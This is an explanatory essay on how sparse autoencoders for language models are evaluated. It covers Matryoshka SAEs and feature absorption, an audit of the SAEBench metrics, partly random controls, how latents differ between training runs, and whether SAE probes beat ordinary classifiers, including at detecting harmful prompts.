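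$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ helps revive latents that have stopped firing. A single encoder produces the whole code, and the BatchTopK rule chooses the active latents from the full dictionary. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last group contributes only to the full one and can specialise.

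The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. There, a request about weapons had the activation $p + c$ (harmful request plus weapons), and the "harmful request" latent could fall to $1 - \delta$ without any reconstruction error. Now put the "harmful request" latent in the first group and the weapons latent in a later one. The first group has to manage alone, and its error is

$$\|p + c - (1-\delta)p\|_2^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

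It can't represent $c$ whatever happens, which accounts for the 1. Absorption adds $\delta^2$, so the training loss now opposes it.

This protection depends on the two latents being in different groups. If both were in the first group, they could still reconstruct the activation exactly at any level of absorption. As this suggests, the number of groups affected the results. With three groups instead of five, Bussmann and colleagues found worse absorption and SCR scores but better loss recovered. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but loss recovered and automated interpretation became much worse.

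On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent on average to represent a word's first letter, while BatchTopK used three. At higher L0 values, the two designs harmed the model's next-token predictions about equally, although Matryoshka still reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

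There is some evidence that the loss of accuracy and the better concept scores have the same cause. Bussmann and colleagues tried giving more weight to the larger portions of the dictionary, which makes the design more like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The harm to the model's predictions fell to about BatchTopK's level, but absorption and SCR got worse.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside narrower ones for "Lily" and "Sue".

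The extra reconstructions made training take about 50% longer. On the chess model described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0, on both coverage and board reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues think this may be partly because the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses much of its capacity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful latents.

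Matryoshka's five wins in SAEBench are also not fully independent. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the same biographies and Amazon reviews, and absorption can lower a sparse probing score. Chanin has since advised researchers not to use SCR or TPP, because of reliability problems. Even without those two, Matryoshka leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The large difference in absorption is the most convincing result, because the training loss should produce it.

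### Larger dictionaries, worse isolation

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretation generally improved for every design. Absorption worsened for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. With the same number of latents zeroed, SCR scores also fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

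The same pattern appeared in Gemma Scope, where the SAEs have up to a million latents. SAEBench gives most of its results as graphs, but Chanin published scores for two of these SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Metric | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.756 | 0.722 |
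| SCR, 20 latents zeroed | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| TPP, 20 latents zeroed | 0.069 | 0.045 |

The larger SAE's latents were slightly easier to describe, but removing 20 of them got rid of much less of the misleading cue. The difference in TPP is no larger than the variation expected between repeated runs. The two SAEs may also differ in L0, so width may not explain all of the differences.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If a small SAE represents gender with 10 latents and a large one uses 60, zeroing 20 latents removes the whole concept from the small SAE but only part of it from the large one. Each of the 60 may still be easy to describe, which would explain why automated interpretation scores move in the opposite direction.

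A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. To test this, SAEBench varies the number of latents from 5 to 500 and reports that most designs still get worse with width. This doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a badly split concept also needs more latents to remove. SAEBench calls Matryoshka the only design whose disentanglement improves with size, but one of its captions reports that ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR, starting from the lowest scores of any design.

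The larger SAEs may also have been undertrained. They saw no more data than the smaller ones, and Karvonen and colleagues say large dictionaries might benefit from longer training. But Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same amount of data mostly avoided the decline, so a shortage of data can't fully explain it.

### The best L0 depends on the metric

Automated interpretation scores were often best at a low L0. Scores for loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP improved as more latents became active, and RAVEL and TPP were best at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. SCR and, in some cases, sparse probing did best at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but accept that no value is best for every metric.

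They suggest that when very few latents may fire, each has to combine several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. That fits earlier experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which setting L0 too low mixed features together. This explanation doesn't account for the disagreement between SCR and TPP, since both metrics zero out latents and measure the effect on probes. In a 2024 result, an untrained SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 9,000 latents active at once, did relatively well on TPP, which Karvonen and colleagues attributed to the density of its code. A high TPP score at a high L0 may therefore come partly from having many active latents to choose from.

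ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, scored highest of all on sparse probing with a single latent when they had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, although ReLU was the worst design on loss recovered. Sparse probing is lenient towards latents that fire too often, which could favour SAEs with so many active latents. The result is also weak evidence for ReLU because sparse probing scores differed little between designs.

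### Two models and a few dozen concepts

Reconstruction results were similar on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, but results for labelled concepts were not. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR, and the patterns for sparse probing, absorption and TPP also differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues think that the smaller model represents professions, spelling and demographic groups less robustly, which leaves less for the metrics to measure. For this reason, they base their main conclusions on Gemma 2 2B.

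That explanation is plausible, especially since the biased probes in the 2024 experiments relied on different cues in different models. But it was made after the fact, and two models are too few to test it. Gemma 2 2B is itself small by current standards. The ranking of designs could change again on a much larger model, and reconstruction error would not predict the change.

The metrics also cover very little of each SAE. With $k = 1$, the 35 sparse probing tasks use at most 35 of 65,000 latents, and the ten classes in TPP, with 20 latents each, use at most 200. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data exist for only a small part of what a language model represents, and that the small number of concepts makes some scores noisy. For unlearning, Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the available test sets. The scores also don't capture what a researcher might learn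 by studying latents by hand.

SAEBench also acknowledges that methods without SAEs do better on several of its tasks, as the supervised method does on RAVEL. It keeps those tasks to cover many aspects of an SAE's quality, and it describes sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. An SAE design can therefore score highest on SAEBench and still be a worse choice for a particular job than a method that uses no SAE.

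Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight metrics into one score. The metrics have different scales and noise levels, and people use SAEs for different purposes, so any weights would be arbitrary. Someone who wants a dependable latent for a general concept may accept Matryoshka's two-point loss in explained variance, but someone who needs the closest possible copy of the activation would choose BatchTopK. A simple average would also give the most influence to whichever metrics varied most between SAEs, so absorption and SCR could decide the ranking while sparse probing would hardly affect it.

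## Whether the concept metrics can be trusted

SAEBench's results on Matryoshka SAEs and large dictionaries are only as reliable as its metrics, which were fairly new and had been tested little. In May 2026 Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, published an audit of six of them: automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version of sparse probing, sae-probes, was added after SAEBench was published. It uses 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, compared with 35 tasks in the original, and tunes each classifier more carefully.

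The audit tests whether a metric's score stays the same when someone repeats the evaluation, distinguishes between SAEs, and rises with SAE quality. A metric can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Repeating the same evaluation

Every evaluation involves random choices, such as which texts train a probe or which latents a language model describes. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, using different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any variation in its score was noise. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and the smallest score difference between two SAEs that a researcher could rely on after evaluating each once.

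| Metric | Mean | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

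If $s$ is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so a test at the 95% level needs a wider margin than usual:

$$|\Delta| > 2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The two Gemma Scope SAEs compared in the last section scored 0.756 (16,000 latents) and 0.722 (65,000 latents) on sparse probing with one latent, a difference of 0.034. The larger SAE has $s = 0.009$, so the threshold for single runs is 0.035, and one run of each would not quite be enough to show that the smaller SAE was better. However, both scores are averages of five runs, which lowers the threshold to $2.306 \times 0.009 \times \sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.013, and the difference is well above that.

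TPP is the noisiest metric here, largely because its scores are close to zero when few latents are zeroed. With 10 latents zeroed, the variation in its scores reached 39% of the mean. SCR is noisier than probing but repeatable enough to detect the large differences SAEBench reported. Results on three other SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, were much the same.

### Changing the evaluation pipeline

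Those figures assume that everybody runs exactly the same evaluation, which in automated interpretation they often don't. Researchers use different text, different numbers of examples and different language models to write the descriptions. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied these choices one at a time on SAEs for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and checked whether each latent kept its score. They measured this with the intraclass correlation:

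$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one latent's score when the evaluation changes. Latents keep nearly the same scores across evaluations when the ICC is near 1, but when it is near 0, their scores change so much that they are almost useless for comparing latents.

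In detection, one of the four scoring methods van der Ben and colleagues used, a judge reads a latent's description and decides which passages activate the latent, much as in SAEBench. Rewording the description barely changed the scores, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. Using a different model to write the descriptions gave ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85. But when they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same text, the ICC fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot, so comparing descriptions doesn't reveal the problem.

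This is compatible with the 0.5% variation in Chanin's audit, which is for an average over 1,000 latents. Averaging over that many latents shrinks their independent noise by a factor of about 32. So the average for an SAE can be steady while the score of the "harmful request" latent that a monitor would use is mostly noise.

Van der Ben and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that differences in pipeline may explain differences between SAE designs in published papers, because pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the design did. For simulation, in which the judge predicts how strongly each token activates the latent, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia and the design for less than 7%. I would discount the part due to the draw, since averaging removes most of it.

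Changing the evaluation text can shift the scores of all the latents together. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of text. Readers therefore can't compare averages between papers that used different text, though they can still compare SAEs within a paper that holds the pipeline fixed. These experiments used a single judge model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 latents per condition.

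### Telling SAEs apart

Chanin tested whether the metrics can distinguish between SAEs by training four very different ones, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents, and evaluating them repeatedly during training on 1.5 billion tokens. A signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between the four SAEs with the fluctuation between checkpoints. It was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for the original sparse probing with one latent, and 1.8 for automated interpretation. It was 1.0 or less for the two components of RAVEL, cause and isolation, so using them to pick the best SAE from one checkpoint would be close to choosing at random.

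SCR and TPP scores often fell as training went on. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluator zeroed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when it zeroed only 10. Taken literally, these scores mean that a barely trained SAE is better than a fully trained one.

Such a decline does not by itself prove that a metric is responding to something other than quality, though Chanin treats it as proof. As absorption shows, training can make latents worse at isolating a concept, and a falling score could accurately reflect that. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because they also do badly where the true features are known.

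A harder test used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups training sampled at each step. Chanin trained each version from three random seeds and split the variance of every score into parts due to the version, the seed and the checkpoint. Only 7 of 34 metrics had a version share that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Four of the seven belong to SAEBench's reconstruction group, one of which measures only the fraction of latents still in use. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

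| Metric | Share of variance due to the version |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.16 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.09 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 |

For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents zeroed, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. If each version had been trained only once, the apparent best design would have depended on the seed. The metrics also hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

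These four versions may be about equally good, in which case a metric's failure to separate them isn't a flaw. But papers on new designs often base their claims on differences of this size, and the concept metrics can't support such claims without several training runs.

Squared error passed this test more clearly than any concept metric, and it ranked the versions in the same order on all three seeds, with the fewest nested groups first. That consistency doesn't make it a better guide to interpretability, because it may consistently rank the wrong version first. In earlier experiments by Bussmann and colleagues, using fewer nested groups improved loss recovered but worsened absorption.

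### Correlation with known features

To test whether the scores track quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs at seven levels of sparsity on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, then compared each score with the MCC, which measures how well an SAE's directions match the true ones. He used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The test could not cover automated interpretation or RAVEL because they need real language.

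Sparse probing did reasonably well. When the label was a single feature that the SAE had room to represent, the correlation was 0.70 with one latent and 0.49 with 16. The drop was partly a ceiling effect. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. For labels that combined several features, which may be closer to human concepts, the correlation with 16 latents was above 0.8.

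TPP with 10 latents zeroed had a correlation of −0.03, so it gave almost no information about which SAE had better directions. The correlation rose to 0.42 when the task used features so rare that the SAEs weren't expected to represent them.

How well spurious correlation removal (SCR) tracked SAE quality depended on how many latents the evaluator zeroed. The correlation between score and quality was 0.65 with 10 latents zeroed and −0.64 with 500, so at 500 better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true directions and the true feature values. With 10 latents zeroed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE has only one or two latents for the misleading cue, so the evaluator also zeroed eight or nine latents it had no reason to remove. Zeroing 500 of these SAEs' 4,096 latents would make that problem much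 worse.

The result for SCR also varied with the artificial data. Across three variants of the data set, with different feature frequencies or strengths, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate a correlation well, but a reliable metric should not often produce a correlation as low as −0.10.

### What remains of the SAEBench results

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence supports this for TPP at every setting that matters. SAEBench found that TPP scores were best with more than 400 active latents per token, but that is now little reason to choose an SAE. The evidence against SCR is weaker at SAEBench's main setting of 20 latents, where its correlation with the true directions was still positive on the main data set. Matryoshka's lead on SCR is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

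The evidence that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well is weaker than it first appeared. For the two Gemma Scope SAEs, it rested on SCR, TPP and a drop in sparse probing scores. That drop was too large to be noise, but it disappears on the 113 tasks of sae-probes, where both SAEs scored 0.763 with one latent. It may therefore come from the particular concepts in the original 35 tasks. The best evidence is now that absorption got worse with dictionary size across SAEBench.

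The audit didn't examine unlearning or absorption, which Chanin regards as a test for one specific fault. Its tests during training used only Gemma 2 2B, with one seed for each of the four different SAEs and three for each Matryoshka version. Its validity test relies on one family of artificial data, which Chanin helped create. A metric passed this test if it tracked either the MCC or the F1 score, and sparse probing mostly tracked the MCC. According to the audit, a metric that passes could still mislead on a real language model.

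### Partly random SAEs

Another way to test a metric is to give it an SAE that should fail. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one part fixed at random values, reasoning that a good metric should score them far below ordinary ones. They used three kinds:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and the SAE learns only when each latent fires.
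- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when latents fire stay random, and the SAE learns the thresholds and the directions.

The summary of the paper gives scores of 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing, which is RAVEL disentanglement. No single control achieved all of these. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B make clear:

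| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the controls as matching trained SAEs, but in their own significance tests, with three seeds each, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance. Explained variance, the reconstruction measure, separated trained SAEs from the partly random controls more reliably here than the concept metrics did.

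Some of the ties between the trained SAEs and the controls are also uninformative, because editing barely worked with either. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 on editing and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

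$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction of length one at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $v$ freely, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That is true, but a latent doesn't have to reach the feature to learn a good deal about it.

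Their best answer to this objection is an experiment with a tighter limit, in which the similarity had to stay at 0.95 or above and the weight on $v$ could therefore be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So most of the concept scores did not come from the learned part of the directions.

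The encoder was still learning when each latent should fire, however, and sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire. Chanin showed this by shuffling a trained SAE's directions among its latents, which left both scores unchanged but cut RAVEL disentanglement from 0.70 to 0.29. He also tested an SAE with random weights throughout, which did clearly worse on all six metrics. Its automated interpretation score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, about what a judge would get by always predicting that the latent is silent.

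The two sets of controls suggest that the metrics can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but are often poor at distinguishing it from a half-trained one. Size may partly explain this. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will track a profession or a language by chance, and only the best one counts. RAVEL's trained mask may also make up for poor directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, and recommend that papers on new designs report the three controls alongside their scores.

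In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues reversed the control by training SAEs as usual on language models with random weights. They still found latents that looked interpretable. Such latents can arise because a random network's activations still depend on the input words, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. An easily described latent therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept. Metrics with a more demanding target can distinguish trained models from random ones. Coverage of the chessboard, for example, was far lower when the chess model's weights were random.

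### Latents that matter more than others

Another weakness of averages over latents is that they give every latent the same weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on a token. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30%. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 will probably miss nearly all ten.

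They divided each SAE's latents into four groups by dominance and tested how well a description predicts how strongly the latent activates. A judge read the description and ranked three passages that activated the latent weakly, moderately and strongly. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The judge got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest.

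That difference is small and varied by SAE design. It was about 6 points for BatchTopK and 5 for TopK, but not significant for Gated or JumpReLU. The pattern persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired about equally often, and on artificial data, where no judge was needed. Dominance measures activation, not effect on the output, so the idea that these latents matter most to the model is an assumption. They do make up most of the SAE's sparse code, which makes them the most important latents for anyone reading it.

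Dominant latents were also more likely to have near duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times the average number. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They almost never fired together, but adding either direction to the activations had a similar effect on the model's predictions. Someone tracing a prediction would see two separate causes where the model may have one. An SAE can have such duplicates and still have low reconstruction error and a low L0.

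### Similar scores from different latents

Two SAEs can have nearly the same scores and still contain different latents. Chanin cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which found that runs differing only in their random seed shared about 30% of their latents. If a researcher finds a "harmful request" latent in one run, the next run may not have it.

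SAEs trained on more data agree more closely on their latents, but their scores change little. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the 500-million-token SAEs on loss recovered, sparse probing and TPP. Absorption was often better with less data. They then matched the latents of each smaller run to those of the full run, using both encoder weights and directions. For a BatchTopK SAE, only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

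If Paulo and Belrose's figure applies here, the 29% may be close to what a second run on the full data would achieve, but the 2% is far below that. An SAE can therefore score much like the full version while sharing almost none of its individual latents.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the latents learned from a fixed fraction of it converge to those learned from all of it. This holds if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. Absorption can break the uniqueness condition, because two runs could have different degrees of absorption and reconstruct equally well.

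The disagreement between runs also has a more favourable reading. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that the latents that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in groups of directions that do recur. On this view, the runs capture the same information but divide it up differently. That would be acceptable for a monitor that reads many latents together. It is a more serious problem for anyone who names a single latent and treats it as a part of the model, which is the use most of the concept metrics are supposed to test.

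## Probing: sparse autoencoders against ordinary classifiers

Someone who wants to detect harmful prompts needs a classifier that works, whether or not an SAE's latents recur from run to run or have the right names. They can train one on the SAE's latents (an SAE probe) or on the raw activations (an ordinary probe). An SAE loses some information, so with plenty of clean data an SAE probe should do slightly worse than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, but thought SAE probes might do better where good data are hard to get.

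An activation in Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the study, has 3,584 numbers. With 50 labelled prompts, many weighted sums of those numbers perfectly separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but most rely on coincidences in those 50 prompts. If an SAE has a latent for harmful requests, a probe limited to a few latents has fewer ways to fit the coincidences. This should also help when the wording of the prompts changes after training, and when some labels are wrong, because a meaningful latent is unlikely to match the errors.

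The argument has a weak point even before any experiment, because building a probe with only 16 latents still requires choosing them from 131,000 candidates, some of which will match 50 labels by chance.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Some labels are easy to read from the text, such as whether it contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

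They ran each prompt through the model and took the activation on the last token at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. For the SAE probes, they picked the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them, with an L1 penalty on the weights. They used 16 or 128 latents from *Gemma Scope* SAEs of three widths, from 16,000 to a million. On the raw activations, they trained five kinds of baseline:

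- logistic regression, the usual linear probe
- logistic regression on the activations' main principal components
- nearest neighbours, which gives a prompt the label of the most similar training prompts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings of each. With so many candidates, the way a researcher picks the winner can decide the result, so they used a design they call the quiver of arrows. Each method is an arrow. A practitioner with a set of methods $P$ picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which they held back from training, and then measures its AUC on separate test data. The researchers do this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added, giving the larger set $P'$:

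$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P')\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big), \qquad p^*(P) = \underset{p \in P}{\arg\max}\ \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(p)$$

An invented example shows why the choice must not use the test data. Suppose that an ordinary probe and an SAE probe are equally good, and that their scores on three datasets differ only by luck:

| Dataset | Ordinary, validation | SAE, validation | Ordinary, test | SAE, test |
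|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Each probe averages 0.81 on the test data. A researcher who takes the higher test score each time gets 0.83, 0.84 and 0.82, an average of 0.83, and reports that SAEs add 0.02. But the higher of two scores can never be below the ordinary probe's score, so this method would never show a loss, even if the second probe guessed at random. A practitioner has to choose before seeing the test results. Going by validation scores, they would pick the ordinary probe for A and C and the SAE probe for B, and average 0.79, which is 0.02 lower than if they had used the ordinary probe for all three.

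In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAE probes at first seemed to beat ordinary classifiers on some very noisy datasets. When they chose methods by validation score instead of test score, they could no longer reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

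With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This was expected, since ordinary probes perform well with that much data.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, which were expected to favour SAEs. They reduced the training set in 20 steps, down to two examples, and in a separate experiment varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The practitioner now chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, but average test AUC did not improve at any setting. These counts also overstate the preference for SAE probes, because with very few examples many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

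The researchers then flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupts the validation labels, so a practitioner could not use them to choose between probes. The researchers therefore compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the 16,000-latent SAE. On average, the SAE probe had no advantage. All these results held on Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs, apart from a few datasets where SAE probes did well.

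The design is slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect, because adding several SAE probes at once gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that did well on validation by luck. But SAE probes also did worse than baselines when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best of each directly. Their use of test scores to decide which SAEs and which values of $k$ to carry forward slightly favored SAEs.

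A more serious objection, from a commenter on the *Takeaways* post, is that all the tests used a single layer, layer 20, which the researchers had picked because the baselines did best there. If a concept has its own feature only at another layer, a probe with a few latents will fail at layer 20, while an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related features. Letting the practitioner choose among layers as well as methods would show how much this matters.

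### A living room in French

The fourth condition was a change in the prompts between training and testing. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, each with 300 altered test prompts. They translated some prompts, changed the spelling of names in others, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Validation data from before the change can't show which method will still work well afterward, so they again compared logistic regression with one SAE probe, which often did worse.

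The researchers could see why in the living-room dataset. Latent 122774 fired on mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99 on English test prompts, but only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent responded more weakly to all of them than to English. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description mentions living rooms and parlours but no language, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

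They also checked whether the SAE probes failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the datasets, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes and had one language model describe them and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered prompts by 0.024 for a dataset about living rooms and by 0.052 for one about whether a text answers a question. The probe needed all eight latents for the third dataset, which was about whether a historical figure was a politician. These gains were small compared with the losses from changing the prompts, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents did not transfer to the altered prompts.

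This experiment is close to what Marks considers a fair test of interpretability, in which someone uses their understanding of the latents to choose which ones to give a classifier. But the descriptions were a poor guide. For living rooms, the language model gave its lowest rank to a latent described as responding to laboratory equipment. On the French prompts, that latent had an AUC of 0.648, slightly above the living-room latent's 0.640. Three datasets are too few to tell whether a person with better descriptions would do much better.

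### Harmful prompts in new disguises

Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent, published in March 2025, tested the same hope on one task. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources to test transfer. The transfer set contained kinds of jailbreaks and harmless but dangerous-looking requests that were absent from the training data. Before training the probes, the researchers removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. They had found some of these differences by inspecting latents.

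An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the transfer set. No single latent could fit the training set, but probes on about 20 latents could. These sparse probes did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the transfer set. The researchers had predicted that they would transfer better than the ordinary probe. Choosing the latents by a different method made little difference.

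The researchers suspected that the test was unfair to the SAEs, which had learned from ordinary web text formatted as user prompts and had never seen the model's own replies in a conversation. Further training on real chat data closed about half of the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results, as did resetting some latents before the extra training or including the probe's training prompts in it. The original training data therefore explain part of the failure, but no version of the SAEs matched the linear probe.

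Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which tests what the SAE preserves without requiring the concept to sit in a few latents. The probes did worse than probes on the original activations by the following amounts:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Transfer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

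The loss of information was almost too small to notice on familiar prompts, meaning those like the prompts used in training, but it was more than 15 times as large on unfamiliar ones. Better reconstruction of whatever the SAE drops would help, but an evaluator who checked the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would conclude that the SAE had kept everything relevant.

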